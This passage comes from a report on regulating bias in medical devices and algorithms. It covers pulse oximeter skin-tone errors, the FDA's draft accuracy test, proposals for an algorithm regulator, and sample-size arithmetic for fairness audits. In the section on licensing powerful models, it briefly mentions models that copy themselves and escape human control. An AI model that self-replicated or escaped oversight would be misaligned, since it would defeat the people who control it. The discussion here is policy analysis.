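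### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood absorbs the two kinds of light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, and software converts the measurements into an oxygen percentage. To calibrate the software, the maker lowers the oxygen in volunteers' blood and compares the sensor's signal with blood samples from their arteries. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light, so a calibration based mostly on light-skinned volunteers can be wrong for people with darker skin.

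Researchers knew that pulse oximeters were less accurate on dark skin long before the FDA acted on the problem. *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Medical Brief's summary of a commentary by Lipnick, Ehie and colleagues, dates the first reports to nearly 40 years ago. *Effects of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximeter Accuracy at Low Saturation*, by Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus, describes a 2005 experiment on 21 volunteers. When true oxygen saturation was between 60% and 70%, three oximeters read too high by an average of 3.56 points on dark skin and 0.37 points on light skin.

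*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) drew wide attention. It compared oximeter readings of 92% to 96%, which doctors generally find reassuring, with arterial blood samples taken within minutes. In records from the University of Michigan's hospital during the COVID-19 pandemic, the true oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of these readings for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. In older records from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

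These errors can affect treatment. *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry and Delayed Identification of Treatment Eligibility Among Patients With COVID-19* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that, among patients with comparison blood samples, the oximeter missed a dangerously low oxygen level at least once in 28.5% of Black patients and 17.2% of White patients. Hospitals used oxygen readings to decide who qualified for certain drugs, and the paper estimates that they recognised Black patients' eligibility about an hour later than White patients'. Both studies used recorded race, which is only a rough substitute for skin colour. Sick patients also often have poor circulation, which distorts readings. The laboratory experiments give good reason to think pigment is a cause, but they don't show how much of the hospital gap it explains.

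In 2013 the FDA advised oximeter makers to include at least two darkly pigmented volunteers in an accuracy study, or 15% of the total if that was more. A study could have as few as ten people. The advice was not binding, and many companies seem to have ignored it. Sleep Review reports that a study led by Johns Hopkins University searched the FDA's published clearance summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the guidance. Some companies may have run the test without mentioning it, but a hospital choosing between oximeters could not tell from the summary.

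The accuracy standard could also hide a disparity. The usual measure is the root mean square error, or Arms, which combines every error into one figure. Suppose 15% of readings come from people with dark skin, for whom the device reads 3 points too high on average, and it has no average error for everyone else. Add a random error of 1.5 points for everybody. The overall figure is:

√(0.85 × 1.5² + 0.15 × (1.5² + 3²)) ≈ 1.9

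The device comfortably meets a limit of 3, and yet it systematically overstates the oxygen of everyone in the smaller group.

The FDA issued a safety warning in February 2021 and consulted expert panels in 2022 and 2024. By October 2023 new draft advice was among its top priorities for the coming year, according to RAPS (2023), a professional society for people who work in regulation. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), published in draft on 7 January 2025, recommends a much more demanding test:

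- The company recruits at least 150 healthy adults and collects at least 3,000 pairs of readings, each matching the oximeter against arterial blood, at oxygen levels from 70% to 100%. None of the volunteers should have helped to calibrate the device.
- Staff rate each person's forehead against the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades. At least a quarter of the volunteers must fall in each of three groups: shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10.
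- An instrument also measures skin colour, so that companies cannot fill the darkest group with people near its lighter edge. From the skin's lightness (L\*) and its position between blue and yellow (b\*), staff calculate an angle, arctan((L\* − 50) ÷ b\*), in degrees. With L\* at 30 and b\* at 15, the result is about −53°. At least half the darkest group must measure −50° or lower.

To pass, the device needs an overall Arms below 3%. The largest difference in average error between any two skin-tone groups must be under 1.5 percentage points when true oxygen is above 85%, and under 3.5 points between 70% and 85%. A similar limit applies to the measured angle. The company has to show all this with statistical confidence, so even a fair device can fail if its study is too small or noisy. The oximeter in the example above would fail on the 1.5-point limit.

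The draft leaves older oximeters on the market. If a current device meets the new standard, its maker can send in the data and add a statement to the label, and the FDA intends to review the submission within 30 days. Undark (2025) reports that the agency also proposed a public list of devices that meet the standard, and that some researchers feared for their funding because of the Trump administration's campaign against diversity programmes. Lipnick and colleagues called the draft a great step forward but warned that it could have unintended harmful effects unless refined. Cost is also a concern, since drawing arterial blood about 20 times from each of 150 people is far more expensive than testing ten.

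The FDA has still not finalised its pulse oximeter advice. Its plan for fiscal 2027, published on 1 October 2026, puts the advice on a second-tier list of documents that the agency will publish if it has the resources (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even a final version would be a recommendation, so a company could propose another way of proving accuracy.

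Some makers have acted anyway. Medtronic has announced clearance of an oximeter processor designed for use across skin tones. According to *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026), Philips reports an Arms of 1.6% across diverse skin tones for a sensor that the FDA cleared in 2026. That is well within the 3% limit, but an overall Arms does not show the gap between groups, which the new test would measure.

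### Missing results for AI devices

According to Emergo, the FDA has authorised more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices, many of which help radiologists read scans. It is often impossible to tell from the public record whether these devices work equally well for everyone.

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale et al., 2024) examined the summaries of 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of study participants, and 81.6% did not give their ages. A company can describe its participants without comparing results between groups. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj et al., 2025) covered 903 devices, 505 of which had a reported clinical performance study. Of those studies, 28.7% gave results by sex and 23.2% addressed age groups.

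These reviews cover only public summaries, while the FDA's reviewers see the full file. The figures therefore do not prove that companies failed to test, or that the devices are biased. But hospitals have to choose devices based on the public summaries, and outside researchers cannot check unpublished comparisons.

The FDA proposed guidance on AI-enabled device software on the same day as the oximeter draft. According to National Law Review's *FDA Dumps Trio of Device-Related Guidances Prior to Administration Change*, the agency advises companies in the draft to consider bias from design through monitoring after sale and to report performance for relevant groups. Taylor lists the final version, which would also be non-binding, among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, along with draft advice on generative AI.

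### When the model changes after clearance

Under FDA rules, a company needs a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA gives a significant change to a pulse oximeter's algorithm as an example. The rule suits hardware that changes every few years, but a company might want to retrain a model every few months, sometimes to correct poor performance for one group of patients. Getting clearance each time would delay the correction by months.

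In December 2022, Congress let companies submit future changes to their products in advance, in a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI software on 4 December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test each new version, and the risks. For example, a company that sells software for detecting skin cancer in photographs could propose to retrain the model twice a year on new images, test each version on a fixed set of cases, and release it only if it still finds at least 90% of cancers in every skin-tone group. Once the FDA clears the plan, the company can release versions that meet those conditions without another submission, but any other significant change still requires one.

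The FDA has since worked on extending the approach to other kinds of device, and made finalising a document on change plans a priority for fiscal 2026, according to MedTech Dive. It has also resisted some pressure to loosen review. In April 2026 it rejected a petition to partially exempt certain software from the 510(k) process, Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *This Week at FDA*.

A change plan covers only the changes a company makes to its model. If a hospital uses the software on patients unlike those in the company's tests, performance can fall for one group without any change to the code, so nothing triggers a new submission. In 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in everyday use, but companies have no general duty to send the agency results by race, sex or age after clearance.

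### Why a powerful agency moved slowly

Bias in pulse oximeters should have been easy for the FDA to address. The device has one purpose, its readings can be checked against an arterial blood sample, and researchers had published evidence of the bias decades earlier. The FDA could also refuse clearance to any new model. Yet it took more than four years after the Michigan study to issue draft guidance, and almost two years later it has not finalized that guidance.

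The FDA had the power to act sooner, because it can write binding requirements for class II devices such as oximeters. It chose to issue recommendations instead, which are easier to produce but also easier for companies to ignore. Its 2013 guidance raised skin colour, but it was optional and set no limit on the difference in accuracy between groups. The FDA's reviews checked how accurate oximeters were overall and whether each was similar to an earlier device, and biased devices could pass both tests.

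The agency's capacity to write policy also appears to be shrinking. According to MedTech Dive, its device centre received 21,780 submissions in 2025, up from 20,727 in 2024, but issued fewer policy documents and stopped publishing its staff numbers.

The best argument for the FDA's approach is the 2025 test. No court has set a comparable standard for a hiring tool, with a minimum number of people in each group, a maximum gap and a required level of statistical confidence. But the FDA wrote the test only after outside researchers had found the disparity, much as independent researchers found the fault in the hospital's cost algorithm. The record supports the claim that an approval agency can turn a known disparity into a test for every new product, if it makes the test compulsory, but gives little reason to expect the agency to discover the disparity first. A regulator of hiring software would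 also have no equivalent of the arterial blood sample, since nobody can measure how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

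## Who has proposed an FDA-style regulator, and what would it do about bias?

The phrase "an FDA for algorithms" comes from the title of Andrew Tutt's 2017 law-review article, which is mostly about machines that behave unpredictably. The article proposes that companies should need a federal agency's approval before they sell certain complex and dangerous algorithms. A company would have to show that its product was safe and effective for its intended use and that the company had guarded against harmful misuse. Tutt wrote in a personal capacity while he was a lawyer at the Office of Legal Counsel, which later produced the 2026 opinion that narrows disparate impact.

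### Tutt's agency

Tutt starts from the problem that it is hard to predict or explain what a learned model will do. When IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, it answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities, and its engineers could only guess why. Drugs are similar, since a company can show that a drug works without fully knowing how, and the drug may have unexpected side effects.

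When such an algorithm harms someone, Tutt expects the courts to struggle. Judges know roughly what it means for a person to be negligent, but have no equivalent concept for software. They may be unable to trace the harm to a particular fault, and may find it hard to divide blame among the firm that wrote the code, the firm that sold the training data and the person who confirmed the result.

His agency could set standards, impose light rules or require approval. As a standard-setter, it would first sort algorithms into classes, so that most would receive no federal scrutiny.

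| Type | Tutt's nickname | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White box | Follows fixed instructions |
| 1 | Grey box | Not fully fixed, but easy to predict and explain |
| 2 | Black box | Difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | Can pass a Turing test, which means being mistaken for a human in conversation |
| 4 | Singularity | Can repeatedly improve itself |

This scale measures complexity, which is a poor guide to bias. The program that rejected older applicants at iTutorGroup would be Type 0, the class that needs least attention. The hospital software did harm because its makers chose cost as its target, and a simple formula with that target would have done the same harm as a black box. Chatbots now pass versions of the Turing test, so a language model that reads CVs would be Type 3 however fairly it treated applicants. Tutt also says the agency could classify algorithms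 by their potential for harm, and a regulator concerned with bias would have to rely on that instead.

The agency would also set minimum performance levels, encourage designs that people can understand, and suggest how coders, sellers and users should share liability.

The agency's light rules would mainly concern disclosure. The mildest would have an outside body certify a firm's code or training data without making either public. A stricter rule would make the firm describe in general terms how its product works and what errors it tends to make, much as listed companies describe their risks to investors. The strictest would let the agency order a firm to publish technical details, overriding state protection for trade secrets.

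The agency's most demanding power would be to require approval before sale. It would agree with the company on studies that could prove the product met the standard, and it could attach conditions to its approval. Tutt's example is a self-driving system approved only for motorways. Selling an unapproved algorithm, or using an approved one for an unapproved purpose, could bring penalties. By the same logic, a hiring tool approved for call-centre jobs could not be used to select nurses.

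### Why one federal agency?

Tutt considers whether states should do the work instead, since they can experiment and have adapted their accident law to new technologies before, including the car. He also takes seriously the complaints of Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, that federal agencies have tunnel vision, set priorities by what is in the news and treat similar risks differently. Tutt answers that a well-designed agency can avoid these faults. He argues that industry can capture state legislatures as easily as federal regulators, and that because software crosses state borders, fifty sets of rules would hold back innovation without making anyone much safer.

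He adds that innovators would probably welcome a federal agency if its approval protected them from local rules and later lawsuits. In discrimination cases, that protection would be a serious drawback. Private plaintiffs such as Derek Mobley have kept pursuing their cases while federal agencies stopped looking for unintentional bias. If approval replaced their right to sue, an agency whose leaders had lost interest in bias could leave them with no remedy.

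Tutt argues against dividing the work among existing federal agencies because one learning algorithm might both drive a car and fly a plane, and two agencies could regulate it differently. Each would also have to learn what the other already knew. But he is inconsistent about how far the new agency's power should reach. At one point he says it would be useful even if other agencies kept primary control of their own technologies. Later he says it must have ultimate authority over the safety of algorithms, whatever product contains them. The choice would decide whether the new agency or the EEOC had the final say over hiring software, a question Tutt does not discuss.

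### How little the proposal says about discrimination

Tutt discusses discrimination mainly in one example and one row of a table. In the example, a company uses a learned model to find promising job candidates, and the model disadvantages people by race, sex or sexual orientation. Tutt says it could be nearly impossible to trace the cause. The training program might contain a mistake, the data might be faulty, the model might have absorbed discrimination from society, or the result might be a fluke.

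The table gives sample performance standards. A self-driving car would have to be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on American roads in 2012. For a hiring tool, there would have to be 95% confidence that the applicants it favoured did not under-represent any protected group by more than 20%. Tutt adapted that limit from the four-fifths rule. Apart from this, he mentions Google's photo software, which labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas in 2015, and says in passing that knowing how an algorithm works will help show whether it is discriminatory.

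Tutt compares his proposed agency with criminal law and tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. He never compares it with a Title VII lawsuit or an EEOC investigation, and that comparison makes his hiring example much weaker. A plaintiff who alleges disparate impact must show that the tool caused the disparity, but need not show whether the tool did so because of a typing error, bad data or past discrimination. A significance test addresses the possibility that the disparity arose by chance. Existing law therefore already addresses the problem Tutt raises, at least in theory.

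Tutt makes a stronger argument about algorithms in general, that lawsuits and bad publicity may correct them too slowly. This is a good reason to check hiring tools in advance, since rejected applicants rarely have the evidence to sue, but Tutt doesn't apply the argument to hiring.

### The models he borrowed

Tutt took much of his reasoning from earlier proposals for new regulators. In *Making Credit Safer* (2008), the law professors Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren argued for a single agency to protect borrowers. As Tutt recounts their argument, bank regulators had the power to protect consumers but cared more about banks' profits, while the FTC was motivated to protect them but lacked the power, and the result was inaction. Congress created the CFPB in 2010, and Tutt recommended its design for the agency he proposed, calling it "remarkably nimble".

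The comparison fits discrimination only in part. The EEOC's whole purpose was to protect workers from discrimination, so in 2017 it had the motivation, but it lacked power because it cannot fine employers or write binding rules under Title VII. The CFPB's later history is also discouraging. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss its director at will, which removed much of the independence that Tutt admired, and the agency has since dropped disparate impact from its credit rules.

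The closest model is *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (2013) by Eric Posner, a lawyer, and Glen Weyl, an economist, who wanted an agency to approve new financial products. Tutt cites them for three signs that a product needs a safety agency:

- judging the product takes expertise that buyers do not have
- evidence of its faults arrives late and is hard to interpret
- a failure could do grave damage

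A hiring model clearly meets the first two conditions. Tutt's examples of the third are power grids, surgery and cars, which can kill people suddenly. A rejected job application is a smaller and less visible harm, so the case for requiring approval of hiring tools has to rest on how many people they reject and how much a job matters to each of them.

Ryan Calo, a law professor, proposed a Federal Robotics Commission in 2014. Tutt adopted his complaint that agencies dealing with similar technologies do not talk to each other. Calo thought that robots raised special problems, but Tutt replied that the change lies in the algorithms, whether or not they run in a robot.

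### A federal office for facial recognition

Unlike Tutt, the computer scientists Learned-Miller, Ordóñez, Morgenstern and Buolamwini put unequal performance near the centre of their plan. In *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild* (2020), they call for a federal office to regulate software that detects, identifies or analyses faces. They chose one technology because they wanted to make specific recommendations and thought automated decision-making in general would be much harder to define.

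The process would begin with a detailed statement of intended use. The maker would say whose faces the system is meant to analyse, who will operate it, where, in what light and with what image quality, which decisions it may support, and which uses are prohibited. A good system should detect when an image is too poor to analyse and return no result, which the researchers say few products did. They suggest making it illegal to use the software outside its stated purpose.

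The intended use would help determine the risk class. Sorting personal photographs would be low risk, and unlocking a phone or renewing a driving licence would be medium risk. Matching a suspect against a database of felons or analysing a job applicant's face to judge suitability would be high risk. Makers and users of medium- and high-risk systems would have to keep records of false matches, missed matches and reported harms, and persistent errors could lead to a recall.

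High-risk systems would need the office's approval for a type of deployment, such as use in shops, and then a separate approval for each particular deployment. The researchers compare this to the FDA approving a drug and a doctor prescribing it to one patient. A medical screening kiosk might need a separate certificate for each region with a different population. Police officers who wear cameras might each need training and certification.

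This second approval covers what a single test at the developer cannot, because the deployer decides whose faces the system scans. It might have helped in the Rite Aid case. Under the proposal, the vendor would have needed evidence that the system worked in shops, a reviewer could have asked about each shop's customers, and Rite Aid would have had to count its false matches.

The researchers hope the office would avoid the FDA's past mistake of accepting trials on narrow groups of patients. Every assessment would cover the software's accuracy for different populations and any bias in how people use it. The researchers also ask whether a product that works worse for one group should move into a higher risk class for that group.

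They are less definite about bans. They accept "categorical bans where deemed appropriate", and the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group that Buolamwini founded, says the plan includes "redlines". But they never list which uses would be banned, and they present careful control of intended use as one way to avoid banning everything. They criticise the temporary bans that some cities had passed, because the same questions return when a ban expires. Their clearest doubts are about software that claims to detect criminality or sexual orientation from a face. They argue that a regulator must ask whether anyone should make such inferences at all, as well as how accurate they are.

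The proposal sets no limit on how much error rates may differ between groups, and would leave an expert panel to decide what evidence was enough for each use. Its account of existing law is also thin, and it wrongly attributes the federal ban on age discrimination at work to an "Equal Pay Act of 1932" instead of the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967. Like Tutt's proposal, it explains little about what the new office could do that the EEOC could not. Congress has not created the office.

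### The evidence behind the proposal

The best-known evidence came from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that classified faces as male or female. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and sorted the faces by skin type. Most of the errors were on photographs of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji retested the three companies' products in 2018, after each company had released a new version.

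| Company | Error for lighter-skinned men, first test | Error for darker-skinned women, first test | Error for darker-skinned women, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |

These figures are now dated, and they concern guessing someone's sex, which is a different task from recognising a person. But they show that publicity can make companies correct a disparity without a regulator. The same follow-up found error rates of 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos, which the first test had left out.

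The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial recognition software, and in December 2019 it reported on 189 algorithms. When the software compared two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The most accurate algorithms tended to have the smallest gaps.

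The result also depends on which people the software compares. Learned-Miller and colleagues point out that some systems in NIST's tests wrongly matched two random people less than once in 10,000 attempts, but more than 30 times in 10,000 when the two people came from the same country and were of the same sex and similar age. A system that does well on a varied collection of faces may therefore do badly in a neighbourhood where most people share an ethnic background.

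Large racial gaps in facial recognition errors have not disappeared. In December 2025 the UK's National Physical Laboratory published tests of the software that British police used to search their national database. At a low match threshold, searches for people who were not in the database wrongly returned a match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. For Black women the figure was 9.9%. The government said it had bought a replacement that showed no statistically significant bias. The gap depended on the threshold, which the police can change, so an approval that covered only the software would have missed part of the problem.

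### What the AI Now Institute took from the FDA

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) is the fullest study of the FDA as a model for AI regulation, and it takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. The institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, gathered former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists to discuss the model. It concluded that "an FDA for AI" was too blunt an idea and that it made more sense to ask which FDA powers would suit which part of the AI industry.

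Its main finding is that approval fits finished applications better than the general models they are built on. An examiner can test a tool that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs because it has a specific purpose, but nobody can list every use of a general model in advance. The institute would still require developers of general models to document the models and their training data, so that others can evaluate the products built on them.

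The institute also stresses that a patient takes a drug for her own benefit, whereas an employer uses a hiring tool to judge someone else. Telling the employer about the tool's faults may not help the applicant, because the employer may not mind them. Doctors have a duty to their patients, and insurers can refuse to pay for a drug that does not help, so both act as a second check when the FDA makes a mistake, but rejected applicants have no one in a similar role.

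The FDA evaluates whether a drug works as well as whether it is safe, and the institute wants AI evaluated for effectiveness too. A regulator could then reject hiring software whose scores aren't shown to predict good work, without measuring its bias very precisely, because the software would have no demonstrated benefit to weigh against a disparity. Title VII already requires employers to make a similar showing, but only after a plaintiff has proved a disparity.

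The institute credits the FDA with making companies produce knowledge. It cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Requiring approval gives companies the strongest incentive, since a company that refuses to do the research cannot sell its product. For bias, companies would have to produce error rates and selection rates by group, which almost no vendor now publishes.

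The institute also sees practical difficulties. The FDA's power depends on a clear moment when a drug goes on sale, but many companies build algorithms for their own use and never sell them. A rule triggered by sale would miss an employer that trained its own model on its past hires, as Amazon did. The FTC, which does much of the existing enforcement against AI companies, also has far less money than the FDA. Its budget was $430 million in 2023, compared with the FDA's $7.2 billion in 2024.

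### Making firms justify their systems first

The law normally presumes that a company's software is lawful until someone shows otherwise. Malgieri and Pasquale considered reversing that presumption in *From Transparency to Justification* (2022) and developed the idea in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023). Under their proposal, it would be illegal to sell a high-risk system without a licence. To get one, the provider would have to show that the system met requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. Regulators could start with the largest companies' most troubling practices, for instance with systems that affect more than a million people. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an official advisory body, had already recommended licensing for algorithms with a significant potential for harm.

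Law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale base their argument on a distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it. An explanation describes how the system reached a result, while a justification names a standard and proves that the result meets it. A bank could explain that its model refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode without showing that using the postcode was fair.

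They take their standards from the EU's main data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be accurate, relevant and fairly used. In their view, fairness rules out discriminating against people or exploiting those in a weak position. They also say accuracy is not enough, because an accurate model can perpetuate an existing injustice. This standard would help with the cost-based hospital software. Its makers could have proved that its forecasts were accurate, but they would have struggled to justify using cost as a measure of need.

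In one of their examples, an employer could not easily prove what the licence requires. They say that an employer looking for the best candidate does not need to know applicants' ethnic origin and should not collect it, but without it the employer cannot compare selection rates between ethnic groups.

They are also unclear about which systems their rule would cover, because the licence is for high-risk AI but they also say that providers should justify every AI system before selling it. Covering every system would give a regulator an impossible amount of work, while covering only high-risk AI would resemble the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft when they wrote. They called the draft a "timid" form of the same approach, partly because it kept companies' evidence confidential. They want companies to publish the justification, or a summary of it, so that people can challenge decisions. Licences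 would also need renewal and regular audits, and people could still sue.

Publication may be the most useful part of the plan for victims of discrimination. A rejected applicant could compare the vendor's claims about selection rates with the actual rates, which most plaintiffs cannot now do until a court orders disclosure.

### Licensing for the most powerful models

Calls for an FDA for AI became much more common in 2023, but most concerned dangers other than bias. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that year that he would create an agency to license AI above a certain level of capability. One test he suggested was whether a model could copy itself and escape. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed licences for releasing the most capable models, and possibly for developing them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023)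 also drew on the FDA to propose oversight of the most capable general models, with recommendations for each stage of the supply chain.

These plans share a name and a legal tool with proposals about bias, but they would create quite different regulators.

| | Regulator for biased systems | Licensing body for the most powerful models |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Worse treatment or outcomes for a protected group | Weapons, cyberattacks, models that escape human control |
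| What triggers review | The use, such as hiring, lending or policing | The model's abilities, or the computing power used to train it |
| Who applies | The seller of the product, and perhaps the deployer | The developer of the general model |
| Main evidence | Selection or error rates for each group, in realistic conditions | Tests for dangerous abilities |

A regulator that used a computing-power threshold would exempt almost every system that has so far produced evidence of discrimination. The pymetrics models learned from games played by as few as 50 employees, and a health-cost model needs little more than insurance claims and an ordinary computer. A regulator that looked only at hiring and lending would not examine whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A politician who supports "an FDA for AI" may mean either kind of regulator, though each would do little of the other's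 work.

Some writers want one agency to handle every kind of AI harm. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* lists bias and discrimination alongside disinformation, cyberattacks, lost jobs and human extinction. An agency responsible for all of these would have to set priorities, and bias would compete for attention with dangers that frighten more people. The AI Civil Rights Act, which its sponsors reintroduced in December 2025, is much more specific about bias but would not require algorithms to be approved before use.

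The two kinds of regulation overlap when a vendor builds a hiring tool on a general language model. The vendor can measure how the tool treats applicants, but it cannot see the model's training data, and the developer may replace the model at any time. A regulator of hiring tools would therefore also need some power over the developer, at least to require the documentation that the AI Now Institute recommends and notice of any change to the model.

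## What would a company have to prove to win approval?

Tutt's is the only proposal for a new regulator that sets a numerical standard for hiring software. It requires 95% confidence that a tool does not under-represent any protected group by more than 20%, which would make the four-fifths rule a condition of approval. In court, a rejected applicant has to show that a gap in selection rates is unlikely to be due to chance, so a shortage of data protects the employer. A company seeking approval would instead need enough data to show that a selection-rate ratio below 0.80 is unlikely, and could not sell its product without it.

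*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains that an outside auditor usually starts by assuming that a model is fair and looks for evidence against it. Anyone who wants to conclude that the model is fair has to start by assuming that it is unfair and look for evidence against that. Tutt's one-line standard doesn't spell out this reversal, but without it a company could win approval by testing so few people that no gap would be statistically significant.

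### How many applicants would the test need?

Suppose a tool really does pass 20% of men and 18% of women. The true ratio is 0.90, which meets the standard, but the company can only estimate it from a sample. Estimates of a ratio scatter unevenly, so statisticians often work with its natural logarithm (ln), whose variance is roughly:

(1 − p₁) ÷ (n₁ × p₁) + (1 − p₂) ÷ (n₂ × p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates of men and women, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers tested. The standard error is the square root of the variance. For 95% confidence, the estimate must lie at least 1.645 standard errors above ln 0.80. For the company to have an 80% chance of getting such an estimate, the true value must lie a further 0.842 standard errors up. With n applicants in each group, that gives:

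n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [(1 − p₁)/p₁ + (1 − p₂)/p₂] ÷ [ln(p₂/p₁) − ln 0.80]²

n = 6.18 × (4.00 + 4.56) ÷ 0.1178² ≈ 3,800

So the company needs about 3,800 men and 3,800 women, and a tool that meets the standard would still have a one-in-five chance of failing. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) prefers the plain ratio to its logarithm except in small samples. Using the plain ratio would raise the figure to about 4,300 of each.

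The groups are rarely the same size, and most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller one. If the smaller group makes up 5% of applicants, the bracket in the formula becomes 4.00/0.95 + 4.56/0.05, and the company needs about 42,500 applicants in all. The table shows how the required number of applicants changes with the pass rates.

| Pass rates of the two groups | True ratio | Applicants needed per group, if the groups are equal | Total needed, if the smaller group is 5% |
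|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 1.00 | 1,000 | 10,500 |
| 20% and 18% | 0.90 | 3,800 | 42,500 |
| 20% and 17% | 0.85 | 14,900 | 171,000 |
| 50% and 45% | 0.90 | 1,000 | 11,400 |
| 5% and 4.5% | 0.90 | 17,900 | 198,000 |

A company would need far more evidence for a tool whose disparity is close to the allowed limit than for one well below it. It would also need more evidence for a tool that rejects nearly all applicants than for one that passes half. Hiring tools for the most sought-after jobs would therefore be the hardest to certify, because they reject the largest share of applicants.

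Real jobs rarely attract enough applicants. In the data that Bommasani and colleagues obtained from pymetrics, the average position drew 2,404 applications. If 5% of those came from the smaller group, the tool in the example would have about a 15% chance of passing Tutt's test, and a tool that treated both groups exactly alike would have about a one-in-three chance.

A company could cut the number of people it needs from 42,500 to about 7,600 by recruiting equal numbers of volunteers from each group, as the FDA's draft oximeter test does with skin tones. But volunteers with no job at stake may answer questions or play assessment games differently from real applicants, and their qualifications may differ too.

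The agency would also have to say whether the ratio compares selections or rejections. Title VII cases usually compare selections, while housing cases usually compare rejections and treat a ratio of 1.25 or more as a warning. The same tool can fail one test and pass the other. If a tool passes 20% of men and 14% of women, the selection ratio is 0.70, a clear failure. The same tool rejects 80% of men and 86% of women, so the rejection ratio is only 1.08, well below 1.25.

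### Small groups and combinations of traits

Tutt's standard covers "any protected class", and the number of groups grows quickly when an examiner combines race, sex, age and disability. If a combined group makes up 0.5% of applicants, a company would need about 408,000 applicants in the 20% and 18% example. Missing data raise the requirement further. Only about 40% of pymetrics applicants stated their race, and at that rate a requirement of 42,500 applicants becomes more than 100,000.

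For very small groups, no result could prove discrimination either. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how large a group must be before a test can detect that a model disadvantages it. If the model rejects 90% of people overall, the group needs at least 35 members, and with exactly 35, the model must reject all of them. A simple calculation gives the same answer. If the model ignored group membership, it would reject all 35 with probability 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, the usual cut-off at one end of a two-sided test.

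Testing many groups also makes it harder for honest companies to win approval. If a tool has an 80% chance of passing for each of ten groups, and the results are independent, it has only an 11% chance of passing for all ten. A company would need more than twice as many applicants to restore the overall chance to 80%.

An agency could set a minimum sample size, as Bommasani and colleagues did when they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants stated their race. Their analysis of Black applicants covered 772 of the 1,746 positions. The agency could instead require only that the data show no significant disparity against small groups, which is a much weaker standard. If it required Tutt's level of proof for every group, it would reject many tools that treat small groups fairly. A weaker test for small groups seems better, provided that the certificate lists the groups the company could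 not test properly.

### When measures of fairness conflict

More data would not settle what the tool should equalise across groups. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 50% of group A and 30% of group B would do the job well. The tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
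| Qualified people selected | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified people selected | 100 | 140 |
| Everyone selected | 500 (50%) | 380 (38%) |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 80% | 63% |

Qualified people are equally likely to be recommended in either group, and the same is true of unqualified people. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) sets out the standard measures, including the difference in true-positive rates, which is zero for this tool. But the tool's selection ratio is 38 ÷ 50 = 0.76, so it fails the four-fifths rule. An employer would also notice that the tool's recommendations are right less often for group B, and might conclude that it is too generous to that group.

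Better engineering would not make the conflict go away unless the tool stopped making mistakes. Write p for the qualified share of a group, TPR for the true-positive rate (the share of qualified people the tool selects), FPR for the false-positive rate (the share of unqualified people it selects) and PPV for the positive predictive value (the share of its selections that are right). The number of correct selections divided by all selections gives:

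PPV = p × TPR ÷ [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

Rearranging the terms gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

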